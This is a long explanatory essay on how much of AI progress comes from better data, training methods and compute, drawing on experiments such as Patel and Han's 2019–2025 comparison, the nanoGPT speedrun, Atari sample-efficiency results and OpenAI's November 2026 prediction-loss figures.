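Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss, because the result would have depended on which text they used for the test. A model has an advantage at predicting text like its training data, so one trained on educational text would have an advantage on textbooks over one trained on pages linked from Reddit. Some text is also easier to predict, whatever the model. Millidge (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, observes that a good model often has a lower loss on difficult mathematics than on a stranger's blog, because mathematical writing follows stricter patterns. nanochat's loss fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte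 when Karpathy changed the text, but according to the log, the two numbers are not comparable.

They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. For a given score, they compared the compute that the old and new versions needed to reach it. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP level, the savings were:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total saving | Saving per year |
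|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

(The total in the last row is the yearly figure compounded over six years.) Better text therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection, then fitted a model in which each recipe and collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. The model explained 88% of the variance. They trained each combination only once, so they can't separate interactions from noise in the other 12%.

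But gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. Multiplying the two savings, 12.0 and 3.7, would give a combined saving of 44-fold, about three times the measured figure. One possible reason for the gap is that a 44-fold saving would mean reaching the same score with only 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a model that small may be too limited for either improvement to help much.

### Making larger amounts of compute usable

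Patel and Han still think model research mattered, mainly because it let developers use much more compute. As models, passages and clusters of chips grow, the signals inside the network can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Much of this concerns trainability, which is distinct from both expressivity and efficiency.

Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, explains how several components remove such limits. One is the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Without it, the effects of the layers multiply. If each of 50 layers makes a signal 20% stronger, the signal grows about 9,100-fold, and if each makes it 20% weaker, the signal shrinks to about 1/70,000 of its original strength. Training then fails or changes only a few of the layers, even though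 the deep network could represent a good solution. With residual connections, the effects mostly add instead of multiplying, which keeps much deeper networks trainable.

Another component, QK normalization, keeps attention scores from growing too large. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave the first token 93.6% of the weight. If the scores were ten times larger, that token would get all but about one part in ten trillion. Small changes to the network's parameters would then have almost no effect on the output, so the gradient would be close to zero and gradient descent would make little progress. Scores tend to grow with the size of the model, and rescaling the queries and keys prevents this. According to Millidge, QK normalization hardly changes the loss of small models but is vital for training large ones stably.

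Some of the other changes save a resource that training FLOP does not measure. To write each new token, a transformer has to read the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, and moving that much data can take longer than the arithmetic. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads share a set, the model reads an eighth as much data. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, so they can be much larger. Millidge puts the largest at around 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter for every token.

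Trainability and efficiency are hard to separate here. Millidge suspects that most bottlenecks start as small inefficiencies and compound as models grow, until further growth achieves almost nothing. The compute-equivalent gain from removing one would then be close to 1 in a small model and enormous in a large one. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the September 2025 model in Scher's forecast used nearly 400,000 times as much. Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 therefore probably leaves out much of what newer recipes contribute at the frontier.

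Engineering has a similar effect. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that large training runs have used about 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, without much improvement. The reader argued that most engineering work on such runs only offsets the extra time that larger clusters spend passing data between chips. Byrnes warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. A forecast that counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute would include the gain twice.

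### Reasons to doubt the 12-fold figure

Patel and Han warn that better text might help large models less. A small model has little capacity, so learning useless text leaves less room for useful text, whereas a large model can learn more of both. Filtering also leaves less text to train on. To make some models cheaper to run, developers now train them on up to 100 times as many tokens as Chinchilla scaling recommends. With a heavily filtered collection, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works less well than a larger collection of lower average quality.

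How collections rank also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions, computer code and medical papers, scored worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect the Pile to do better at larger scale. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming or patent law. A collection can therefore score well because its text resembles the test, and developers who keep the highest-scoring of several collections will tend to select for that resemblance. Millidge makes the same point when comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2, which may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008 but isn't tested on them.

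Gundlach raises a different doubt, that a gain from using text more efficiently can be mistaken for a gain from higher-quality text. Karpathy matched GPT-2's accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, less than a third of the number GPT-2 was probably trained on. But GPT-2's training went through a small collection about ten times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. OpenAI could have saved much of the compute by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach estimates that, with the amount of text held fixed, better quality accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. Patel and Han chose the best number of tokens at each level of compute, which removes part of this problem. However, their comparison still counts a larger collection as better data, and OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens.

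### Text written by a stronger model

Developers also train models on text that stronger models have written, which is called distillation. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason for the roughly threefold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. One commenter objected that distillation should produce only a single jump, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the small models keep improving because the large ones do. For example, a model with 40 billion parameters distilled from a newer large model might match one with 100 billion distilled from an older large model. The commenter accepted this for distilled models of a fixed size.

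But distillation moves part of the cost to the teacher. Suppose that a small model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score on its own, but only 10²³ with a teacher that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The student seems to be ten times as efficient. If the developer built the teacher only for this purpose, though, the two together used about ten times as much compute as the small model would have needed alone. Twelve students would have to share the teacher before the method saved compute overall, even without counting the compute needed to write the text. (In practice, developers usually want the large model anyway.)

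Hiring human experts to write training data adds a cost that FLOP counts don't include. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text or new text by human experts. Their collections were mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the 12-fold figure is little guide to the kinds of data developers now spend the most on.

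### The nanoGPT speedrun: a fixed text collection

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun shows how much methods can improve when the training text stays the same. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a text collection called FineWeb. They compete to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Loss is a fair measure here because everyone uses the same text.

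According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Karpathy's starting version from 2024 took 45 minutes. Contestants cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year, about 19 times faster. They changed the optimizer, the non-linearity, the way the model encodes positions and many other things. Gundlach puts the total gain by 2026 at roughly 30-fold. Almost all of it came from using fewer FLOP. Faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1, perhaps because the starting version was already well optimized.

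Gundlach treats that starting version as typical of 2019 methods and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Multiplying the gain by about 10 for better text and better use of it brings the total to around 300. By this estimate, methods contributed more than data, the reverse of what Patel and Han found.

The two results measure different things. Speedrun contestants tune their methods for one model size, one collection of text and one target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Methods that have to work at many sizes would therefore probably gain less than 30-fold. Patel and Han used published recipes, which developers had not designed for this contest, and tested them on benchmarks, so their 3.7-fold gain is not an upper limit on what better methods can achieve with fixed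 text. Both results support a substantial gain from data, but neither the 3-to-1 ratio nor Gundlach's opposite ratio is likely to hold in general.

Some parts of the contest may have little room left for improvement. In one version, contestants can change only the optimizer, the initial weights and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on this version for two weeks, with about 10,000 training runs, and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. The agents working on nanochat cut its training time by 18% over two rounds, but they could also change the architecture.

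### Whether better data counts as efficiency

Comparing GPT-2 with nanochat supports the first premise of the argument that only efficiency has changed. Both are transformers, and nanochat's January model had about half as many parameters as GPT-2, not counting its embedding tables. Nobody has suggested that it beat GPT-2 by representing functions that GPT-2 could not. Better data also counts as software progress.

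In Patel and Han's experiment, the larger saving came from changing the training data, with the recipe held fixed. Calling the gain "only efficiency" leaves this out. Better data does not improve a model's ability to learn from a given set of examples, and improvements in data may not follow the same trend as improvements in chips or training methods. Developers can filter the existing web only so far, and Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic text can make up for that limit.

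Extra compute can make up for worse data in some cases but not in others. In Patel and Han's experiment, a moderate amount of extra compute made up for older text on the easy benchmarks. Millidge argues that a model trained on ordinary web text would need an enormous number of parameters and examples to learn advanced mathematics, because it would first learn the countless patterns that are more common in that text. And if the training text contains too little mathematics, no amount of compute spent on the same pages will remove the resulting error, which Bottou and Bousquet call estimation error.

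## Learning when data is scarce: games and small text collections

Extra compute can still often make up for a shortage of data. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports that researchers cut the amount of play needed by Rainbow, an Atari-playing program, by more than a factor of ten. They did this mainly by updating its network more often for each frame it saw, in one case using 32 times as much compute per frame. A tenth of the frames at 32 times the compute each comes to about three times the compute in total, so sample efficiency rose while compute efficiency fell. A developer with plenty of data can make the opposite trade. The two kinds of efficiency therefore need separate measurements.

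### Games and simulated robots up to 2020

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, which are easy to produce in a simulator. The most play that any project used for a single Atari game grew 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million frames in 2015 to 90 billion. At 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 39 days of play to 48 years. A real robot can't practice for that long, so Dorner asked how much less data newer methods needed to get the same result.

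Like Hernandez and Brown, Dorner fixed a level of performance, then used published training curves to find how many frames each method took to reach it. An exponential curve through the best results at each date gave these rates:

| Task | Time for the data needed to halve |
|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
| Moving a simulated body, given its exact state | 5 to 24 months |
| Moving a simulated body, given only images | 4 to 9 months |

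The ranges are wide because the rate depends on the task and on the level of performance. These rates can't last. On one image task, making a simulated figure walk, a single frame would be enough within six and a half years if the trend continued. Most of the papers that supplied the curves aimed for high final scores rather than fast learning. If researchers started to care more about sample efficiency, the curves would improve even without new ideas, as Rainbow did.

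### Two hours of Atari

The usual test is now Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is 1.85 hours of play, about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Each game's score is rescaled:

rescaled score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 means performance equal to the human player's. Most of these averages come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The last row comes from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero.

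| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DQN, with 500 times as much play | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.96 |

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human on both averages with two hours of play. It learns to predict the situation and reward that will follow each move, and tries out sequences of moves in this learned model before choosing its next move. Training also pushes its predicted situations toward the ones that actually follow, so it learns from every frame, even when the score doesn't change. The second version also uses its latest model to re-evaluate old experience, so it learns more from the same two hours.

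The mean overstates how well these agents typically play. In Breakout, EfficientZero V2 scored 400 against the human's 30, a rescaled score of 13.8, and this game alone adds 0.53 to the mean. In Private Eye, it scored 100 against the human's nearly 70,000. It beat the human in 15 of the 26 games.

The 2024 record seems to have stood. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* still called EfficientZero V2 the state of the art in July 2025, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.10 for a single model that plays all 26 games. The newest result is in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), but it uses a different average (the mean of the middle half of the scores), so it can't be ranked against the table. On that average, BBF scored 0.84, and five BBF networks that pooled their estimates scored 0.96 with about 8 times the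 compute. A single network of roughly the same total size took 14 times the compute and scored only 0.72, so extra compute can replace data, but only with some methods.

### What a second reading is worth

Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists three ways to use extra compute on a fixed amount of text: make more passes over it, train a larger model, or change the regularization (measures that discourage a model from memorizing its examples).

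*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of further passes over a text by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. Suppose a model trained for four passes over 100 million tokens reaches the same loss as it would have with 310 million fresh tokens. The 300 million repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as another 210 million fresh tokens would have, so each was worth, on average, 0.7 of a fresh token.

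In the main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The best number of passes over a fixed text is smaller for larger models. With a billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

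Training on the same text too many times can make a model worse. Where Chai and Xiong could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run was worse about a quarter of the time, nearly always after many passes with little text per parameter. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an older type of scaling law that doesn't account for this harm, because it assumes that extra passes add less and less until the effective amount of data reaches a ceiling.

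### Regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens and let compute grow. With standard settings, more passes over that text and more parameters each eventually raised the loss on new text, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75.

Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up, so weight decay favors patterns found in many passages over quirks of a single passage. The best setting for their largest model was 3.2, against the usual 0.1. At a step size of 0.001, a weight that the examples no longer push up keeps 90% of its value after 1,000 steps with a setting of 0.1, but only 4% with 3.2. With this change, larger models again performed better than smaller ones.

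The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights and combine their predictions. Suppose three models give the correct next word probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%. Their losses are 0.51, 0.69 and 2.30, or 1.17 on average. The average probability is 40%, which gives a loss of only 0.92. Averaging probabilities in this way never does worse than the models' average loss, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. (Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, with a similar benefit.)

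| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Best loss | Data saving over the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| The same, with unlimited ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite size. The best models actually trained saved a factor of 2.09 without ensembles and 3.75 with an ensemble of five. The finished model need not take much compute to run, because one small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

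They also tried this on mathematical text, with a pretrained model. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single model trained on 73 billion. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and better settings alone had raised the single model's score considerably at 4 billion tokens.

The NanoGPT Slowrun reverses the speedrun's rules by fixing the text at 100 million tokens and leaving compute unlimited. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold data saving. By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) had raised the saving to 12.9-fold in *q0*. They save a copy of the model every two passes through the text rather than training every ensemble member from scratch. After each save, they make the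 training steps large again, which pushes the model toward a different solution. Each new copy is also trained to imitate the one before it, and a separate sample of text is used to set each copy's weight in the ensemble. They see this as a practical relative of Solomonoff induction, which also combines many explanations of the same data.

The winning recipes pass over the text far more than five times. In the tenfold baseline of Mandal and colleagues, each of the eight models made 32 passes, helped by heavy regularization. So the point where repetition stops helping depends on both the text and the training method. Training all eight models took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is more than six times as much as nanochat's January run.

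### How much a child hears

Even after a twelvefold saving, language models would need far more text than people do.

| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | At most 30 to 40 million |
| Child by age 13 | About 100 million |
| College-aged adult | About 350 million |
| Pythia, a research model with 160 million parameters | About 230 billion |
| Large language models | Trillions |

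The first and last rows come from *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), and the adult figure comes from *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). The other two rows come from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which gives a range of 50 to 200 million words by age 13. A model trained on 10 trillion words has processed 100,000 times as many words as a typical 13-year-old has encountered.

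The BabyLM challenge tests what models can learn from a human amount of language. Its tracks include one with 10 million words and one with 100 million (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023, *Call for Papers*). The first round drew more than 30 entries (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). The contest compares test scores at a fixed number of words, so its results don't directly show how much data a method saves. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of word meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text.

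Frank found that children also improve at learning. From vocabulary records of 1,841 children, Frank estimated that a child's odds of saying a given word grow roughly as age to the power of 11 to 13. At a power of 11, a 10% increase in age nearly triples the odds. If children learned equally from every hour of speech they heard, the odds would rise by only 10%. GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration. The records are parents' reports of the words their children say, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to talk rather than learning words.

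### Whether the gap matters

People who follow Chollet in defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills see this gap as AI's main shortcoming. Much human work involves situations that nobody has recorded thousands of times, so a worker who needed thousands of examples of each new idea would be of little use. Q Labs argues more narrowly that data will eventually limit progress because compute is growing much faster.

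One reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A reader commenting on sdpmas's link to *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) suggested that the human brain had been learning for half a billion years before birth. Evolution can't have passed on anything like trillions of words, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. But it could have passed on a better way to learn, and a good built-in assumption can save a lot of data, as it does in convolutional networks. This reply explains the gap, but AI developers would still have to find those assumptions to close it.

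Children also see, touch and ask questions, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats its comparison as only illustrative. The weak results on meaning in *Baby Scale* are what we would expect if the other senses matter, though they don't prove that they do.

A third reply is that pretraining shouldn't be compared with childhood. A trained model can pick up a new word or rule from a few examples in its prompt, as an adult can. Frank answers that this ability typically appears only after training on far more data than any child receives. Both points can be true, because a model can need a lot of data during training but only a little to learn a new task afterwards.

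Finally, models may not need to close the gap. A developer needs to train a model on trillions of words only once, and every copy benefits. Language models trained this way already write and program well. The argument is strong where text is plentiful or a good simulator exists, but much weaker for robots and for new fields with few records.

### Compared with compute efficiency

On Atari, Dorner's rates mean that the data needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, close to the 1.7 that Hernandez and Brown found for compute in image recognition. A cruder estimate is that the data needed halved about every nine months, since EfficientZero beat DQN's median score less than seven years later with a 500th of the play. This faster rate probably overstates the progress, because nobody had tuned DQN to learn quickly. Since 2021, researchers have mostly compared agents after two hours of play.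 A rise in the median score from 1.09 to 1.29 can't be converted into a data saving without the agents' full training curves.

For text, there is too little evidence to estimate an annual rate. The savings of 4 to 13 times all date from 2025 and 2026, but weight decay and ensembles are decades old, and developers had little reason to push them this far while new text was easy to get. The tests used at most a few billion tokens, and although Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist at larger scales, nobody has shown it at trillions. These savings also can't be multiplied by the compute-equivalent gains in earlier sections, because the savings require extra compute.

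## Prediction loss published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Leading developers seldom disclose how much compute and text they used to train a model, so outsiders who estimate the rate of software progress often have to guess. In November 2026, OpenAI instead published a measure of the result of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the prediction loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later.

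### Prediction as compression

OpenAI measured the loss on held-out text, which the models had not seen in training. The text is internal OpenAI source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model. The sender doesn't need to transmit what the receiver's copy can already predict, and a standard coding method uses only about −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. Adding up these bits gives the length of the compressed text, so a lower loss means a smaller file. (This doesn't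 count the model itself, which both sides must already have.)

The next table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column gives the probability that would produce the same loss if the model assigned it to every token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Compressed size of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
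| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | about 125 kilobytes |

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. This is plausible for source code, because understanding what a program is for makes its next line easier to predict than knowing only the grammar of the language. He therefore wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to base common safety standards on it.

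The average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 tokens are easy, with a loss of 0.7 each, and ten are hard, with a loss of 7 each. The average is 0.763. If a new model cuts the loss on the hard tokens to 1, perhaps because it learned to find bugs, the average falls to 0.703. Another model could reach the same average by getting slightly better at the easy tokens, perhaps because it learned how the company names its variables.

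A model's loss also does not show which abilities it has. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki forecasts new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not specify what they will be.

### The faster fall since February 2026

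METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

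The earlier rate is an average over a period in which the loss fell very unevenly. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as METR's first line falls in three and a half years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it then hardly changed for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. So part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

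It is tempting to convert the fall in loss into effective compute, but the answer depends on the loss that no model could avoid. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, the modern transformer's loss above that floor fell as compute to the power −0.093. Applying the same exponent to OpenAI's fall from 0.91 to 0.76 gives these results:

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Increase in effective compute |
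|---|---|
| 0 | 7-fold |
| 0.3 | 21-fold |
| 0.5 | 134-fold |

The exponent comes from tiny models trained on web text, so these numbers show only how uncertain the conversion is. Knowing the increase would still not show how much came from more FLOP and how much from better methods or data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That chart would help separate the two, because models that improved only through more compute would stay on the old curve, while models with better methods or data would fall below it.

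### Why the loss might have fallen faster

One possible reason is better methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from gains in compute efficiency. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used more compute.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines more compute with a third explanation, a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements and its supply of compute kept growing. The company then fixed its pretraining problems and used everything at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Since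 outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, OpenAI would have had time for another, larger run. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

A fourth explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in a burst as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast does not show that AI caused the break in February 2026.

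Finally, the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artifact of the measurement. Recent models are trained more heavily on code, so they might have improved more on this test than on other text. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss for the same reason. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can change the loss per token even if predictions are equally good. For example, a text with a total loss of 90 has a loss of 0.90 per token when split into 100 tokens, but 1.00 when split into 90. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the models might have improved somewhat during the period when the chart is flat.

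The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Better methods | Lower loss than older models at the same training compute |
| More compute | New models on the old curve of loss against compute, and a slower fall once spare compute runs out |
| Backlog of research | A few large drops, then a slower fall, with no similar break at developers that kept scaling |
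| AI help with research | A fall that stays fast or speeds up, including at other developers with similar AI tools |
| Measurement artifact | A much smaller break on other kinds of text, or after correcting for tokenizers |

Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence for a backlog at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. We would expect this difference if OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, which could have come from better methods, more compute or AI help. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

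Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a mixture of other text. Ivanov used only text newer than the models' training data and corrected the losses for the models' tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that the whole break is an artifact of OpenAI's choice of code. However, the test didn't include any of the losses OpenAI published.

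A backlog combined with unused compute seems the best explanation for why the break at OpenAI was so sharp. It would also change the forecast. METR's second line covers only about nine months, too short a period to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a few large steps. Over the four years to November 2026, METR's two lines together give an average fall of about 0.047 a year. The three rates imply very different waits for a fall from 0.76 to 0.70:

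| Rate used | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Average over four years | 0.047 | 15 months |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | under 5 months |

If the backlog explanation is right, the middle rate is the most sensible starting point. A loss that keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027 would be strong evidence against that explanation.

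### The same loss with very different abilities

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. These scores fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index combines many benchmarks using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

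The loss does not reflect this gain because it is measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning. The test also does not let a model write out intermediate steps, so it excludes what o3 gains from the extra compute in its chain of thought. Pachocki notes that chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. Similarly, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised the company's models' capabilities, as measured by the ECI among other things, while hardly changing their loss.

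The two measures also differ in timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability had sped up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Those models brought a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025, when their rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speedup from reinforcement learning, arriving later, while others credit coding agents that help with AI research.

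OpenAI's capability scores therefore started rising faster while its pretraining loss was nearly flat. When the loss started falling faster in 2026, the ECI and METR's own capability index did not start rising faster. On December 5 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. According to Techkoll's summary, they think models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Scores on benchmarks that allow long answers depend on both, and OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two.

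For example, suppose a capability index rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 3 points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of long answers. In the second year the numbers are reversed. The index rises steadily, even though the contribution of better prediction has quadrupled.

METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and calls it only a possible explanation. One of Epoch AI's results is consistent with it. The measure that did not speed up with reasoning models was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may give models less chance to benefit from working longer. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

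Ivanov used the same 19 models, all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much progress the loss does not measure. A simple equation based on each model's release date and its base model's loss explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

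This estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. It also leaves out the effect of the original move to reasoning, because every model in the sample already used reasoning. At Ivanov's rate, a 22-point gain with no change in loss would take more than three years, but OpenAI released o3 about eleven months after GPT-4o. The release date may also reflect other changes, such as training text that better resembles the benchmarks, so reinforcement learning may not account for all 6.9 points.

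### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss would account for improvements in methods and data. If these improvements cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer that keeps using the same number of FLOP will have nine times the effective compute after two years. Tenobrus favors loss over compute for this reason, but doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

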